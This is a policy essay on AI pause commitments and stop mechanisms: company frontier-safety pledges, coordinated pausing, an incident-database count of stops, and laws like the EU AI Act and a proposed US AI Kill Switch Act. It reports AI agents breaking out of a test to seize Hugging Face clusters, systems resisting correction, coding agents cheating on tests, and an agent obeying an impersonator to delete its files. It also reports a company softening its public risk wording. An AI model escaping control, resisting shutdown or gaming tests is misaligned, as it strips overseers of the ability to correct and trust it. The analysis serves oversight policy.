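Many people had taken the promise literally. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company's future decisions. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the weights from state-backed hackers. Habryka had told them that such protection was unachievable, and had predicted that Anthropic would weaken the requirement before it had to meet it. He considers the change a broken promise, even though the text always allowed revisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

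Williams and Freund also worry about the public signal. Giving up revenue shows that a company believes its own warnings, and they expect a report describing unacceptable risk to attract less attention if the company releases the model anyway. They fear that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own, without adding anything in return. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

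Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception later, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which can cover models it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades publicly. Williams and Freund like both but complain that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". Anthropic later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports.

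Their argument is weakest in assuming that a promise nobody expects the company to keep is worth little. Karnofsky's own account suggests that this promise did affect behavior, because nobody at Anthropic would have felt pressure to avoid triggering it if everybody there had thought it empty. That pressure pushed people to build safeguards when the safeguards were within reach, but otherwise pushed them towards finding that the model wasn't dangerous. A pause commitment therefore seems to work best when a pause is least likely to be needed, which is a serious limitation in a last-resort control.

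### Crossing the threshold once it was cheaper

Anthropic soon faced a test of whether a milder consequence would make it more candid. The present policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, if better methods and more computing together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would produce about an 81-fold improvement. The threshold closely resembles the highest research threshold in the old policy, one of those Karnofsky expected to force a pause.

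On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate statement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. Its plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, better tests of its safeguards and reports open to outside review, but not a pause.

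Judging by expectation was the cautious choice, because the usual measures show an acceleration only after it has happened. But Anthropic had been less forthcoming in its August Risk Report, where it wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read that version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

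In Anthropic's favour, the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. But the public wording was more reassuring than the private wording, five months after the pause commitment had been dropped. Evidently there were still reasons to stay below the threshold, even though crossing it no longer carried the harshest penalty.

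Securities law may also have influenced the November announcement, since a company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up.

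Three weeks later the company did slow some of its work, although its policy didn't require this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay initial training of its next models by six weeks or more, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race.

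These are all cheap pauses, because customers keep the models they have, research continues, and Anthropic can resume whenever it likes. Investors didn't seem to mind. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), though share prices move for many reasons.

Laboratories give up little by pausing, partly because the pauses change so little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that delaying the training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model used for this estimate slightly underestimates the delay, but even a week would be short compared with the six-week pause.

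### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul promises

As written, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a stricter condition for pausing. The 2025 version required adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also required them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. One way a model could qualify as Critical in hacking was by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

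It is easy to argue that OpenAI had already built such a model, given the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They took control of parts of several of Hugging Face's computer clusters, and nobody had told them to attack the company. But one company's servers are not "many" critical systems, and a platform for sharing models may be easier to break into than a power grid. The definition leaves plenty of room for argument, and OpenAI decides how to interpret it.

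Even when OpenAI thought that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it kept only some of the model's workloads paused, and it began rewriting the framework. The public saw a series of narrow, reversible pauses that fell short of the open-ended halt in the 2025 text. That may have been the better response, since the company could keep doing safety research. It also suggests that a developer facing a disruptive tripwire will look for a less disruptive way to honour it.

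OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, was looser from the start. If a model was approaching a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or deployment or add other measures, such as more precise tests, so it never strictly had to pause. In 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

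The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, have the firmest wording. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below them. This promise has no exception for what competitors do. But the commitments are voluntary, no regulator enforces them, and each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with them, because it reserves the company's right to proceed at a level of risk it thinks the industry as a whole should not accept.

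Sorting the promises by what became of them gives a fairly consistent picture:

| Promise | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Active since May 2025, with the security standard narrowed that month | Kept, after a revision |
| Anthropic's evaluations every three months | One round three days late, then a six-month interval | Revised |
| Anthropic's pause if safeguards aren't ready | Dropped in February 2026 | Revised before any test |
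| Anthropic's goal of better internal jailbreak testing by January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 | Kept early |
| OpenAI's halt at the Critical level | Partial pauses on Astra, then a rewrite of the framework | Partly tested |
| Google DeepMind's hold on development or deployment | No publicly known use | Untested |
| The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy | No publicly known use | Untested |
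| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | Announced on 30 November 2026 | Too early to judge |

The developers kept the promises they could fulfil by doing more work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched everyone in its bug bounty programme. It had only moderate confidence that it could do this, and it finished almost three months early. No company has yet kept a published promise by giving up a model it could otherwise have sold. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any model warranted that, so the record doesn't establish that they would refuse, but they tend to revise promises that could cost them sales before finding out whether they would keep them.

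### Making a pause cheaper by sharing it

If competition makes a pause so costly, developers could pause together. Suppose four developers each account for a quarter of a danger that would cause $100 billion of damage. A two-month pause costs each developer $1 billion in delays. A developer that pauses alone also loses $3 billion to its rivals and removes only a quarter of the danger.

Even if that developer cared as much about everyone else's losses as its own, it should pause alone only when the chance of danger exceeds 16%. If all four pause, they spend $4 billion to remove the whole danger, so the threshold falls to 4%. The difference is greater for a selfish developer that would bear 4% of the damage. It would never pause alone, because doing so would save it only $1 billion even if the danger were certain. It would join a pause with the other three at a 25% chance of danger.

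*Coordinated Pausing* set out an early scheme for developers to coordinate pauses. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and any developer whose model fails pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They study the capability, add safeguards and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Most company promises lack such a restart condition. In the scheme's weakest version, the pauses are voluntary and rely on public pressure. An agreement among competitors to hold back products may also break antitrust law, so the companies would probably need government approval.

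If every laboratory paused whenever anyone's model failed, a false trigger at one would stop all of them, so the total losses from mistakes could rise even as each developer lost less from its own pause. A laboratory might also be slower to report a failure that would stop its rivals and its customers' other suppliers, or quicker to report one if it was already behind.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and points out that it is for preparation, not for a slowdown now. That probably helped the letter gather signatures. But the letter itself doesn't stop any development, and the signatories can't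 commit their employers to using the tools.

Amodei went further in September, calling for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The law would apply to every US developer, so none would lose ground to another by obeying it.

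Lifland estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians and are very uncertain. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Under Amodei's version, a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, much as traders adjust to a known halt threshold.

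Anthropic's 14-day version drew harsher criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. If dangerous capability were six model generations away, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Having a fallback makes a pause easier to bear, but this one also defeats much of the pause's purpose.

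Lifland is more positive, estimating that the 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. It would also give the company practice at pausing. But the wait ends after 14 days, whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model. The delayed training run at least depends on Anthropic being satisfied with its progress, though the company hasn't published its criteria.

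The larger disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then resume slowly if the talks failed. Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to Amodei's plan from the opposite direction to Lifland, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A waiting period would burden a company less if it had already adopted one, though 14 days is far shorter than 60.

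OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is a commitment to pause at shared limits, so a developer that stopped at one would expect its rivals to stop there too.

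The limits need a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Laboratories can calculate it easily, without arguing about whether an amateur could really make a weapon. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A laboratory at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use the computing for reinforcement learning instead, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan still published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

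## Who may order a stop, on what evidence, and how it ends

A developer can rewrite its own promise to pause but not a statute, and few statutes deal with stopping an AI system. For Fable 5, US officials relied on an export control. To study this gap, Perez counted how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and read the rules that might require it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The count uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version holds 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.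 AI was incidental in 187 cases, which left 1,213.

The models' answers matched in about 80% of these cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez decided some of the disputed cases personally and settled the rest with fixed rules, defaulting to the answer that weakened the paper's argument when no rule applied.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80% of the total. Of the 241 stops, companies and other private bodies made 76, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34 by cutting the system off. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the mechanism most people picture when they hear "kill switch".

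The 80% figure depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez records no stop there, because the harm was already over. But Uber's suspension of its driverless tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, counts as a stop. The two cases are hard to distinguish, and a looser rule would produce a lower figure.

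The source also makes stopping look rarer than it is. People report things that went wrong, so the database seldom includes stops that prevented harm or stops for dangers that never existed. Perez acknowledges the first omission. The second matters just as much here, because anyone drafting a law from this record alone would see the harm from stopping too seldom but none of the harm from false triggers.

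### What was missing

Perez found that none of the 972 unstopped cases was impossible to stop. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology to do it.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
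|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Autonomy made a similar difference. Authority was the missing part in 87% of cases involving tools that don't act on their own, but in only 5 of the 35 cases involving systems that carry out many steps with little supervision. A law that lets an official order a stop would therefore do little about an autonomous system with no working means of stopping it, unless the law first required someone to build one.

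The overall result, that authority was missing in 80% of the 632 cases, depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez set a rule that harms from AI-made content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, count as gaps in authority, reasoning that the main thing missing was a legal duty on platforms to remove the material. A reader could just as reasonably say that the main thing missing was technology to screen out such content reliably. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases where authority was missing. If all 249 counted as missing technology instead, the share would fall to about 41%. The results for physical harm and autonomous systems don't depend on that rule, but they cover few cases, and Perez hadn't planned that breakdown in advance.

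The 340 cases in which someone had a way to stop the system but didn't use it bear most directly on the choice between pauses and shutdowns. Some of those people might have acted if the stop had been easier to reverse, but that couldn't have helped anyone who had no switch. The classification is also weakest for this group. The two models put 273 of the 972 cases in different groups, and leftover cases were counted as unused stops by default.

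Perez also found that stops were more common in incidents with more autonomous systems. Somebody stopped the system in 18% of incidents with tools that don't act on their own, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with the most autonomous systems. The data don't show why, but one possible reason is that driverless cars need permits, which a regulator can suspend. About two-thirds of the 120 incidents in the most autonomous group involved physical harm, so the pattern may not hold for software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop. A Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

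### What forty laws and policies require

Perez then read forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian act barely qualifies, because it cuts off only one customer while others can keep using the system. If a business customer alters a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours.

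Of the seven laws, Vietnam's, Korea's and the EU's AI Act provide for stopping a system while it operates. Under Vietnam's law, developers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also demand a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The power is broad, but Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency, because no particular body is responsible for using it.

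None of the forty sources fully covers how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and who may restart the system. An agent may run on one company's servers, call a model on another's, and use tools belonging to several more. If one company shuts off its part, the rest can keep running. Two provisions partly address what happens after a stop. China's 2026 measures require a provider to keep the relevant records, and the EU AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state.

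A rail disaster shows why the state of a stopped system matters. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train of crude oil overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes were on to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez recounts that Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how to leave a stopped train. An AI agent halted halfway through a job could need similar rules, for instance on cancelling tasks it has already scheduled.

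### Europe's stop button

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and education. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed.

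The duty to suspend requires fairly little evidence, which suits a stop that the deployer can easily lift. But the deployer usually can't inspect the model and relies on what the provider tells it. Perez points out that the provider profits from continued use and also writes the instructions that the deployer uses to judge the risk. And a hospital that suspends a faulty system stops it only in that hospital.

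No public authority can trigger a system's stop control directly. A national authority that finds a dangerous system can give its operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can act itself if the operator doesn't. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble product recalls and are too slow to stop an agent that is already copying passwords.

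Under the Act's original timetable, the stop-button and suspension duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for those systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### California's vetoed shutdown rule

California's legislature passed a broader requirement, SB 1047, in 2024. Developers of the largest models would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the model, its training and any modified versions they controlled. They would also have had to specify in advance the conditions for doing so, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them.

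California and New York have since passed laws that make large developers report critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez notes that neither law gives the authority receiving the report power to stop the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would create that power at the federal level. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It covers AI systems developed using computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices, and companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

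Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require graduated responses to a credible risk, from throttling or disabling one capability to suspension, shutdown or a switch to an earlier version. The bill thus favours stops that are easier to reverse, although the department could decide not to require the graduated responses.

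Its emergency power is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. That could mean the system:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through conduct its developer or operator didn't intend;
- concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
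- escaped control, by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Three of these require no injury or financial loss, so the government could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. But a test showing that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not be enough, because nothing would have happened yet. The government's power to issue orders under the bill is therefore narrower than Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested in describing the bill as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

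The bill is also a rather poor fit for the two cases that prompted it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as an answer to the problems exposed by Fable 5 and the Hugging Face break-in. The Fable 5 jailbreak wasn't clearly a covered incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and the bill excludes anything in "structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, but it would be better for the bill's text to settle that before another break-in.

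On the other hand, the definition of lost control could cover far too much. A coding agent that cheats on its tests is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Models do this often enough that the government might claim at almost any time that a covered incident had occurred. Its response would still have to be proportionate, and any dispute would mostly be about whether it was.

### How an order would work, and how it would end

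A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the model did), tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Preserving the weights would let the company recover from a mistaken shutdown.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for its first answer. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the bill covers, a total shutdown for that week would cost about $9.6 million in sales. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

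Disobeying an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The $20 million maximum is about fifteen times the smallest covered company's daily revenue from AI. But a company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so paying the penalty would be cheaper than shutting down completely. A company of that size would probably be more concerned about a court order, which the department could ask the Attorney General to seek.

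The bill sets no expiry date or restart condition for an order, and it names nobody who can declare the danger over. The 48-hour petition comes too soon to help a company that needs three weeks to repair its model. If the Secretary did nothing after the repair, the company could ask for the order to be lifted, but the bill gives it no right to an answer. At first, Anthropic had no stated condition to meet either.

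The American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows a better way to end a stop. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes and before anyone had established the cause. China and Europe had already grounded it. The order set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020 the agency lifted the order and specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The stop was long and extremely expensive, but airlines could work towards a finding that the agency had the authority to accept. The agency also grounded the Boeing 787 over battery faults in 2013, and let it return once airlines had modified the battery system, before the accident investigation had finished.

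Perez proposes that an emergency AI order should state its reasons, list the conditions for resuming and name who can certify that the company has met them. It should also expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary. Because the order expires, officials must keep justifying the stop, which protects companies from a forgotten order. But a missed deadline could also end the stop on a dangerous model, so the period shouldn't be so short that officials spend it preparing the renewal.

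### Where the bill stands and who objects

Congress had not passed the bill by late November 2026. Lieu, who had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the session after the midterm elections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

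Public debate has been rather one-sided. Roll Call's article *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quoted the sponsors and two AI-safety groups but no opponents. Supporters argue that the power would help the industry too. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared it to brakes, which let people drive fast, and expects customers to trust developers who can shut their agents down.

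TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the most practical worry, what happens to businesses that depend on a model when the government turns it off. The bill's graduated measures and its mention of backup systems partly address this, but they help only if the department requires a fallback and the customer has a usable one.

Another objection is that officials might act on poor evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic complained about the process in June. Perez notes that the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process "grounded in technical facts". The bill improves on the export order by defining incidents and allowing an appeal. It would require the Secretary to report the reasons to Congress but not to the company, which couldn't fix anything without them.

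Outsiders could also misuse a stop by impersonating the person in charge. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent obeyed him, shutting itself down, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges. A company needs a reliable way to check who sent a stop order, especially when it must obey quickly.

### Orders that destroy the model

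Some American orders already go further than the Kill Switch Act would. The photo-storage company Everalbum trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the face data and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with that data. Everalbum had 90 days and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The Commission later ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to make a similar deletion and banned it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

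Everalbum's models needed no restart condition because the objection was to how the company had made them, which no later test could change. If the company had only paused them, it would have kept the benefit of data it shouldn't have used. A stop that can't be undone suited this case because the relevant facts were about the past and the authorities could establish them before acting. In an emergency, officials usually have to act before they know the facts.

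The same wording would be far harsher for the developer of a large model. If a developer had trained a $100 million model partly on one unlawful set of photographs, an order to delete everything built "in part" from them would cover the whole model and any later versions based on it. The developer would have a strong reason to hide a copy, and a hidden copy is hard to detect. Perez notes that both orders rely on the company's sworn word. A destruction order may therefore give less certainty than it seems to, unless inspectors can verify the deletion.

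### Who should pay for a false trigger

Perez finds that the rules requiring a way to stop an AI system don't settle who is liable for stopping one wrongly. No single liability rule will suit the person who raises the alarm, the company that stops the model and the official who orders the stop.

Railways protect passengers who make honest mistakes. Pulling an alarm in London is an offence only if the passenger acts "without reasonable cause". The train operator Greater Anglia still recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. These delays are a nuisance, but they don't justify removing the alarms.

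People may also need encouragement to use a stop. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. This one case is weak evidence that the campaign worked, since riders may instead have remembered news of the death.

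An engineer at an AI company faces a harder choice. Suppose the engineer expects blame B for a needless pause and blame M for a missed danger. Pausing is then better for the engineer personally when the chance of danger is above B/(B + M). Equal blame gives the same 50% threshold as before. If legal immunity cut B to a tenth of M, the threshold would fall to about 9%. But the alarms in the earlier example were right only about 1% of the time, so M would have to be roughly a hundred times B for the engineer to benefit from pausing on one of them.

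Immunity from lawsuits is unlikely to be enough, because most of the blame for a needless pause would come from managers and colleagues. An employer could reduce that blame by promising not to punish reasonable pauses, and then praising someone for one that turned out to be unnecessary. California and Connecticut protect safety staff at frontier AI developers who report serious dangers, but this protection doesn't give them the authority to stop anything. California's refinery rules come closer, letting any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

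A company that stops a model may also have to compensate its customers for the interruption. Protecting the company from those claims would make it more willing to stop the model, but it might then call an ordinary fault a safety pause to avoid paying. Limiting the protection to short pauses that the company reports to a regulator would remove most of that temptation.

Government orders to stop work can do damage that outlasts them. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced it with another that had much the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf, permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the halt may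 not have been the only cause.

Compensating companies for mistaken stop orders would make the orders easier to accept and might make companies more willing to report problems. But if the money came from the regulator's own budget, officials would hesitate to order a stop, as an engineer does. Full compensation would also give companies less reason to prepare fallbacks. And someone would have to decide whether the danger had been real, which Anthropic and the government never agreed on.

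A government could avoid that argument by paying for delay instead of for mistakes. It would state in the order what the company had to show, then pay a fixed amount for each day the model stayed off after the company had shown it. The company would bear the cost of the investigation and repair, while officials would have a reason to answer promptly. But officials might respond by setting conditions that no company could meet, such as safeguards that nobody can bypass. An independent reviewer would need the power to strike out such conditions, preferably within days.
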